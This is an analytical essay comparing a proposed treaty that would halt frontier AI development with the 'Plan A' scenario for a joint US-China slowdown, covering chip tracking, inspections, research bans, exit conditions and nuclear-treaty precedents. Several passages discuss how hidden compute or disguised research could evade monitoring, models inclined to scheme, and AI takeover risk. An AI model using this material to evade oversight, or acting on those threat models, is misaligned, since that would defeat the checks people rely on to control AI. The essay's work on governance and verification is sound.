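An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

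The veto is probably needed to get both countries to join, but it leaves a large gap in verification. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, gives the inspected state no right of refusal, though no country has ever requested such an inspection. If either country refused an inspection, the other could at least treat that as a sign of cheating.

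States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing power inside member states, which gives them some reason to join. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to constrain non-members because a deal limited to the United States and China would hold only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

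### Finding the chips

Governments would first require owners to declare their chips, then compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for.

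Satellites can find large sites without the host country's help. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Smaller sites are harder to see, and many are still large enough to break the cap:

| Size of hidden site, in H100s | How easily outsiders can find it | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
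|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Its cooling resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's | 12 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

These times make the problem look worse than it is, because a model trained just above the cap would be far behind today's best. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than three years at a site with 1,000 chips, but could take four months at one with 10,000. The most worrying case is therefore a deliberately hidden site of about 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

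The draft's timetable is also optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster, but an appendix allows two years for clusters with 16 to 100 chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

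Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors could limit the risk of secret training by fitting slow cables between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample themselves and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. This would help inspectors find undeclared work, but they would still have to decide whether the declared work was legal.

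Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three rely on people and three on technology:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to introduce | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Little preparation needed | People may lie well |
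| National intelligence | In use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Need development | Analysts need separate, trusted computers |
| Security features inside chips | Weak versions exist | Insecure chips may need replacing |

A government can't rely on the technical methods yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until engineers have made substantial progress. Scher and colleagues suggest that strong controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would stay on site, and operators would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors couldn't check. The halt could therefore begin before the technology was ready, but some useful data centres would stand idle.

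Engineers could practise verification before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing checks on chips that the United States sells abroad, for example by having an auditor direct a live video tour of the data centre where they are installed.

People who build, supply or work in a secret data centre can expose it, so the draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation and offer asylum to them and their families. Intelligence agencies would investigate other leads, and members would promise not to hide violations from one another's satellites.

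The hardest check, on what people ask existing models to do, has become more important since November 2025. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because it wasn't clear that the models of August 2025 could advance AI much just by running. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. Inspectors would now have to check how existing models are used as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would take more invasive monitoring, but their draft doesn't work out how to do it.

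### Why research is harder to police than chips

A large training run needs a building full of hardware, but researchers can test many ideas with very little. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The treaty lets anyone own twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster.

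Lawmakers also have to define which ideas the law bans, and a researcher may not know in advance what a project will lead to. For example, a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one.

Three things make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1% to 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

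AI systems that can do research could undermine all of this. A model is easy to copy and harder to detect than a person, and a sufficiently capable one would let a secret project proceed without human experts. However, monitoring a model raises fewer objections than monitoring a person.

Scher lists 28 measures in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
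| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, monitoring of work computers, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening what users ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and data |

Some measures could start quickly. The American financial regulator, the SEC, already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other measures are weak or unfinished. Scientists haven't shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff, and a clever user might disguise banned research well enough to get past an automatic screen.

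Checking training code is one of the most useful measures because it can expose secret research without inspectors having to find the laboratory. If a hidden group discovers a better training method and tries to use it in a large declared data centre, inspectors there would see an unfamiliar method in the code and could ask where it came from. The check fails if the group also has a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

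These measures would take away a good deal of freedom. Computer scientists are used to publishing their code and ideas, but some would need permission before starting a project and again before publishing it. Officials could read their work messages, interview their friends and track where they were employed. Under the strictest measures, researchers would work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could suppress harmless research.

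Automated review would reduce the intrusion if it passed only suspected violations to a person. But officials would have to trust the reviewing system to be competent and honest, and the treaty exists because its supporters don't think anyone can guarantee that.

### What the halt is for, and how it could end

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly so that researchers can solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. A government might join for another reason, such as fear of mass unemployment or of losing its nuclear deterrent. These other motives would make the treaty easier to sign but also harder to end, because a government worried about jobs might want to keep the halt after researchers had solved alignment.

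Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses four tests to judge seven possible arrangements for ending such a halt. One is accuracy, meaning whether the halt would end only when the danger had passed. Another is verifiability, meaning whether everyone could tell that the condition for ending it had been met. The other two are how much freedom each country would keep and how well similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

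| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
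| Agree on the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety comes closest to the purpose of the halt, and Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion. But a company that wants the halt to end will work hard to pass whatever test the treaty sets. One group of researchers tested a model's resistance to misuse for 3,000 hours, and no tester got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When they opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days, so a treaty that had accepted the first result would have ended the halt too early.

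The quiet-period option has a similar flaw, because a few years without incidents under strict limits would be weak evidence of what would happen once the limits were gone.

Finke recommends combining several of the options. The halt would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties then couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one.

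Scher and colleagues would give the treaty no end date, though the council could change it. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of proven success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse.

Finke's plan could end the halt too early, since a country can refuse to extend it whatever the state of safety research, whereas the draft could prolong it unnecessarily, since the United States or China can refuse to lift it even if researchers have solved the problem. People who expect alignment to take decades should prefer the draft, because it continues the halt by default, but those more concerned about the harm from delay should prefer Finke's plan. Its fixed end date would, however, let companies prepare to race as soon as the halt expired.

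### What nuclear treaties suggest

The 1991 START treaty is one of the best precedents for Scher and colleagues' plan. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, which required both to retire thousands. The two countries told each other where their weapons were, shared data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They did this without trusting each other, which shows that rivals can let inspectors into some of their most secret sites when both gain from it.

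The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because uranium enrichment also has civilian uses. Iran could enrich uranium for power stations but had to keep the uranium's purity and quantity far below what a bomb needs. Inspectors monitored the supply chain as well as the finished material. In return, the UN lifted most of its sanctions.

| Agreement | Duration | Terms for leaving | What happened |
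|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months' notice | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
| Iran deal | Main limits lasted 10 to 15 years | No formal notice period | The United States left in 2018 |
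| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, and surrender or destruction of AI chips | Not adopted |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months' notice | Not adopted |

These agreements failed despite good inspections. The United States left the Iran deal even though the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, and Iran later exceeded them. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

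New START ended on schedule, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep to the treaty's limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The presidents of all three countries discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November without reaching a major agreement (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). The halt in Finke's plan could lapse in the same way if governments failed to agree on what came next.

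AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains China's reluctance. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so a freeze would leave it far behind. The draft AI treaty would set the same training cap for every country, which is fairer in principle. But each country could keep running its existing models and chips, and the United States has more chips and better models. Beijing might therefore see the halt as preserving the American lead, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

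The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for the supply chain. Enriched uranium and advanced AI chips both need rare equipment that only a few suppliers make. It is weaker in three other respects:

- **Civilian value.** A country that scraps a warhead loses no useful product. One that stops AI development gives up medicines and income, and companies will lobby to get them back.
- **Copying.** A thief who steals a warhead has one warhead. A thief who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies, and inspectors can't count them as they count missiles.
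- **Improving methods.** The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink much from year to year. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling threefold each year, according to Scher and colleagues.

A country could also break an AI treaty much faster than a nuclear one. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, which left time for other countries to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. That run wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, but other governments would have very little time to find out whether it would.

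### Better algorithms and the cap

That threefold yearly fall in compute requirements is a serious technical objection to the plan. Over three years, requirements would fall by a factor of 27. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would then take less than 4 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could do in about 27 days. To keep the original two-year safety margin, the treaty would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to less than one.

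Officials could lower the limits, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that their ability to detect hidden sites would be the first part of the system to fail. Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to prevent this, but the ban is the part of their plan that inspectors can check least well. If it cut research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of progress would take ten years, and the treaty would stay useful for decades. If hidden AI systems kept doing the research, the treaty might stay useful for only a few years.

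### Whether enforcement could start a war

The draft permits members to bomb a data centre, which could mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that states already attack programmes they fear, as in Iran, and that clear rules would make violations and misunderstandings less likely. A member that used force would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and couldn't take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

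That promise wouldn't bind a country outside the treaty, which is the most likely target. The council would review each attack, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The rules might therefore restrain smaller members, but they offer little protection against a mistaken attack by either of those two countries.

The risk of war is a strong reason to bring every nuclear-armed state into the treaty before enforcing it. It is a weaker reason to prefer racing to build superintelligence, because a race could also provoke an attack.

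### Whether monitoring gives states too much power

A government that registers chips, approves research and reads researchers' messages could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk but think a race is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

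The reply persuades only people who think superintelligence may come soon. Anyone who thinks it is distant would see the treaty as creating surveillance powers now to protect against something that may not happen. The rules on chips are easier to defend, since they would not affect most people and small businesses. The research rules would apply to universities and could punish people for ideas. A legislature could limit the danger by giving those powers an expiry date, even if the treaty itself had none.

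### Whether politics forbids it

Trump opposes robust regulation, and Beijing rejected even a slowdown that kept American chip controls. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, but they think it would if leaders accepted a 10% chance of human extinction.

Opinion in the United States has moved somewhat in their direction. In an October poll cited by josefely, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published the same day, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. But people who think AI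 is moving too fast may still reject inspectors, particularly Chinese ones, in American data centres.

A crisis could change that quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led to deep and fairly rapid cooperation between bitter rivals, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 also led to such cooperation. But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan, because chips would keep spreading in the meantime and the crisis might be the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

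Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. Governments would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then tell each other about large training runs, test inspection methods and only later accept binding limits. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September resembles one of these early steps. The two countries could take the next few steps before deciding whether they want a halt or a slower joint advance, because both would require a reliable count of the chips.

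## Plan A: a joint slowdown by the United States and China

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the United States and China continuing to develop AI together, at a controlled speed. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty, by contrast, would halt frontier development and leave the restart for later. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

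*AI 2040* has six named authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They assume that the American government chooses wisely, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which features an interview with Kokotajlo.

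### The sequence

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). An American president elected in 2028 proposes a deal to China, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and establish where all the existing ones are. Chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors.
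2. AI development stops temporarily.
3. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres, where each country can check what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment.
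6. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that alignment has succeeded, people hand some powers to AI systems, such as a veto over launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Until then, the plan relies mainly on keeping the AI systems inside secure data centres rather than trusting them. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see whether it is keeping to the agreed ceiling. There is no global regulator. AI companies stay in business and keep selling their models.

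*Plan A* describes a slowdown that wouldn't feel slow. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". Many readers found these numbers far too high. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also considers them optimistic, but agrees with another commentator that slower growth would hardly change the recommendations.

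### What a hidden 1.5% could do

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is less optimistic, leaving about 5% of today's frontier chips unaccounted for, but they asked what investigators could find, while Plan A assumes that both governments help.

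Plan A also assumes that China hides everything it can and uses it to build superintelligence in secret. Alexander reports that Plan A estimates this would take more than a decade. A reader asked online why a secret project would take so much longer than an open race, which would take about a year. The AI Futures Project answered that the secret project would have far fewer chips. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029 and uses about half of it for AI research.

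The authors also estimate that ten times as much compute makes this kind of research about five times as fast. Suppose the rule works in reverse, and that 100 million H100s would reach superintelligence in a year. These are the times for smaller, hidden projects:

| Hidden chips | H100 equivalents | Time to do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 12 years |
| 0.5% of the world's chips, one author's median estimate for a competent Chinese project | 1 million | 25 years |
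| The secret project in the scenario | 500,000 | 41 years |
| 1.5% of China's own chips, if China has 8% of the world's | 240,000 | 68 years |

The real times would be shorter because a secret project could use research that others published. A reader worked out that the secret project in the scenario would succeed around 2044, about 14 years after the pause.

The answer also depends heavily on how much compute speeds up research. If ten times the compute only doubled the speed, three million chips could do the work in under three years. No single company in a race would have all 100 million chips, either. If the leader could do the work in a year with 25 million, a secret project with three million would need between four and five years. So the ten-year estimate is plausible, but it isn't a safe minimum. One author puts the chance at around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal, or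 is about to and forces the two countries to act sooner than they want.

Building more declared chips makes a hidden stock of fixed size less important but harder to rule out. Three million chips are 1.5% of a declared stock of 200 million. If the declared stock grew a hundredfold, they would be 0.015%, and inspectors would have to account for 99.985% of the total to be sure that nobody was misusing that many.

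### Why the plan doesn't go more slowly

The authors don't want to wait fifty years, partly because of the hidden chips and partly because they expect the agreement to decay, as several nuclear treaties have. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the agreement would have an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50.

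Better chips and algorithms would undermine Plan A over time, as they would the draft treaty. Eventually a university's computers would be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments could delay this only by holding back much of the economy or watching people very closely. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, build up while the world waits for AI that might reduce them. He thinks this is a reason to limit any delay to decades.

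Plan A also questions whether extra time is useful in itself. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, shares Amodei's doubt that developers could have learned much from a pause in 2023. Larsen replied that Plan A recommends advancing quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Researchers would have the relevant systems to study and a vast amount of expert AI labour to help them. Bostrom similarly advises advancing quickly and pausing late, though the pause he recommends is usually much shorter.

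### Publishing the research

Under "total research transparency", companies would publish how they train frontier models, including their architectures, algorithms and alignment methods. They would keep the weights secret and customers' use of the models private.

Kokotajlo argues that this would speed up safety research and show outsiders what values a company was putting into its AI. It would also make the agreement easier to enforce and let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government controlled the best models. And a company would have less reason to race for a better algorithm if its rivals could copy it immediately.

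But a secret project could copy it too. One of the authors gives rough estimates of this trade-off for three policies:

| Policy | Progress in capability that a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate the auditors almost completely | 7% | 0% |

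Plan A is meant to limit the leak by getting most AI progress from more chips, which a thief can't copy. Regulators in each country would also restrict new algorithms.

One reader argued for the opposite. Open publication has produced most of the advances in AI so far, the reader said, so governments should punish people for spreading new methods, as the United States has done with military radar. Another reader pointed out a flaw in letting only American and Chinese officials see the research. If someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project is open to stricter rules if there is political will, but worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

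Two other objections are harder to answer. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, so the policy is difficult to reverse if it goes wrong. Companies might also keep racing even without secrets, because publishing a discovery brings prestige and its inventor can use it first. According to a reader who had interviewed him, Dean conceded that slowing algorithms would depend mostly on regulation. Openness about safety practices is easier to defend. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling rivals how strong each of them is can make a race more dangerous, but Plan A also binds the rivals to a common ceiling.

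### The power to destroy each other's data centres

By the time an agreement collapsed, the world would have far more chips than when the agreement began. To address this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China telling them to continue, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

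If one side broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking its rival's territory. An owner who expected a seizure could also wreck its own machines to keep them from the enemy. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in storage, sized to restore the balance of power from before the deal. The aim is that neither side would then gain from breaking the deal.

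The locations have practical problems. One reader objected that Mongolia's whole grid supplies only about two gigawatts, and the authors replied that builders would put up new power stations along with the data centres. Another critic doubted that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada was a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money were good enough.

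### The accumulated chips

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed objection to the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the chips that accumulate during the slowdown to dry wood that a city piles up while it holds back a fire. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By Plan A's own rule, each hundredfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about 25 times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

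Algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish methods that regulators then judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. By then, many more countries and companies would have enough chips to try. Each might fear that another was about to start and decide to go first.

Whether this is a good reason to reject Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if the risk is only 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

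Davidson's figure of fourteen hours is probably too short. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps in research take time however many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. A later, faster explosion might also be safer than an earlier, slower one if researchers had used the intervening decade to learn how to align AI. Still, even an explosion lasting several weeks would leave governments very little time to respond.

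Plan A accepts the danger on the premise that chips are easier to guard than ideas. Spare chips would also let companies choose safer methods that use more computing power. For example, a company could run a large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one whose reasoning people can't follow.

Davidson suggests doing the reverse at first, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. He isn't sure this is safer, since software leaks more easily to secret projects, but he argues that it is easier to undo. If progress through software looks too risky, a government can build more data centres, though that will take a while. If it has already built them and the threat of destruction turns out not to work, it will find them very hard to give up.

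### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The threat fails if detection is slow. A country that hid its violation for a few days could copy its new model and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also secretly disable the mechanism that switches off the chips, or send troops to defend the data centres. Davidson therefore suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres.

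He worries most that if one country broke the deal, the other would decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. In Plan A, that fear of retaliation would discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

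Suppose China thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing all this. It should carry out the threat only if that would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If the economy came to depend so much on AI that a catastrophe was only twice as bad, the reduction would have to exceed 50 points. The threat therefore becomes less credible as the chips accumulate, which is also when the plan most depends on it. Davidson suggests a possible remedy, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

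Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed a related kind of deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. One of the three complained in the online discussion that Plan A hadn't cited their work, and the AI Futures Project apologised and promised to add a reference.

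| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a prior agreement | No | Yes |
| What triggers an attack | A rival's bid for dominance, as each state judges it | A breach of agreed rules |
| Where the targets are | Mostly on the rival's own territory | In third countries |
| Smallest response | A covert cyberattack | Cutting off the messages that keep chips running |

Sabotage is easier to start than a joint slowdown. A cyberattack that spoils a training run takes few resources, so a rival has reason to believe the threat. But without agreed limits or inspectors, each state has to guess how close its rival is, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend steps to reduce these dangers, including clearer rules about escalation and some verification.

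Plan A's threat looks more stable in its first years, when the two governments have just agreed on the danger and have less to lose by acting. It also allows for small punishments, since a country could in principle cut off a single data centre for a day. By the late 2030s, the threat's stability would depend on leaders being willing to wreck their own economies over a suspected violation, possibly within hours. Sabotage, by contrast, is least reliable at the beginning, when states haven't agreed on what they are trying to prevent. Neither system would work for long if one state could make rapid progress without the other noticing.

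### Whether inspectors could judge what companies do

Checking where the chips are may be easier than deciding whether a new training method breaks the rules. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

One reader described a scenario in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI easier to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre would harm fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, several other companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme against people, and the American president has to decide whether to confront other leaders over a slightly worse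 test score. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and expected the least scrupulous companies and countries to gain an advantage.

Another reader expected quiet cheating to be more common than open defection. A government might hide forbidden research inside permitted work and never do enough to justify destroying its data centres. The plan's monitoring target is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have checked 99.9% of the compute, but nobody has a figure for how much forbidden work could pass through the monitored systems unnoticed. Davidson adds that a cheat could set millions of expert AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He wants AI companies everywhere to train their models to refuse that work, though the people strengthening the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses.

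### Whether the two countries would sign

The authors expect China to accept because it would otherwise lose. Its leaders share some American fears about AI, and a deal that brought them close to a tie would be better than finishing second. Forethought gives the shares of the world's compute in the scenario:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
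| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Under Plan A, America's compute advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and published research removes most of its advantage in algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes a critic who thinks China might accept equality but would reject any deal that enshrined American superiority. Plan A comes much closer to equality than Amodei's proposal, which would keep the chip controls.

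This makes it harder to persuade the Americans. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today, and that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

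A reader also complained that Plan A treats "China" as one actor, while giving the president, Congress and the AI companies their own motives. An agreement that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still weaken Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would have to sign it. Another reader replied that these leaders could lose their power or even their lives if China lost to the United States. But that argument works only if the leaders believe superintelligence is close, and so far they seem to treat AI as an important but ordinary technology.

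Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. He expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, because they rely heavily on American progress. The US government could start with the kind of cap Dean and Larsen proposed on how much compute companies use for research.

### Power over everyone else

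Plan A would give the United States and China the leading role in deciding how capable anyone's AI may be. Some people fear that the two would jointly rule the rest of the world, and Alexander gives them some reason to. He describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He says the plan doesn't strictly need these countries, because none of them could do much with AI.

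A defender of Plan A can reply that the rest of the world ends up with 45% of the compute and can read all the research, which is far more than it would get if one American company won a race. That would spread wealth and knowledge widely, but it wouldn't give Brazil or India a vote on when to raise the ceiling. A third power would also complicate the threat to destroy data centres. Davidson notes that if some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

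The technologist and writer Ramez Naam objects to the powers governments would gain at home. He thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, and calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Plan A is less intrusive than the draft treaty in one important way, because it rejects surveillance of researchers. But governments would still license large data centres, limit what people could train there and confine AI-run industry to monitored zones.

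Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more sympathetic. He prefers a switch that turns off everyone's chips, including those of whoever uses it, to one that lets a few powerful governments or companies cut off their enemies. His main difficulty is not knowing whether superintelligence is coming soon. If it is, he thinks every option is naive and Plan A is less naive than most. If it isn't, he would side with the plan's critics. He suggests that both camps should agree now on which events would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep to the agreement, because people have already ignored many warning signs they once considered obvious.

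### The demand for a full halt

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doesn't expect it to work. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. In his view, the plan's best chance is to produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders stop altogether.

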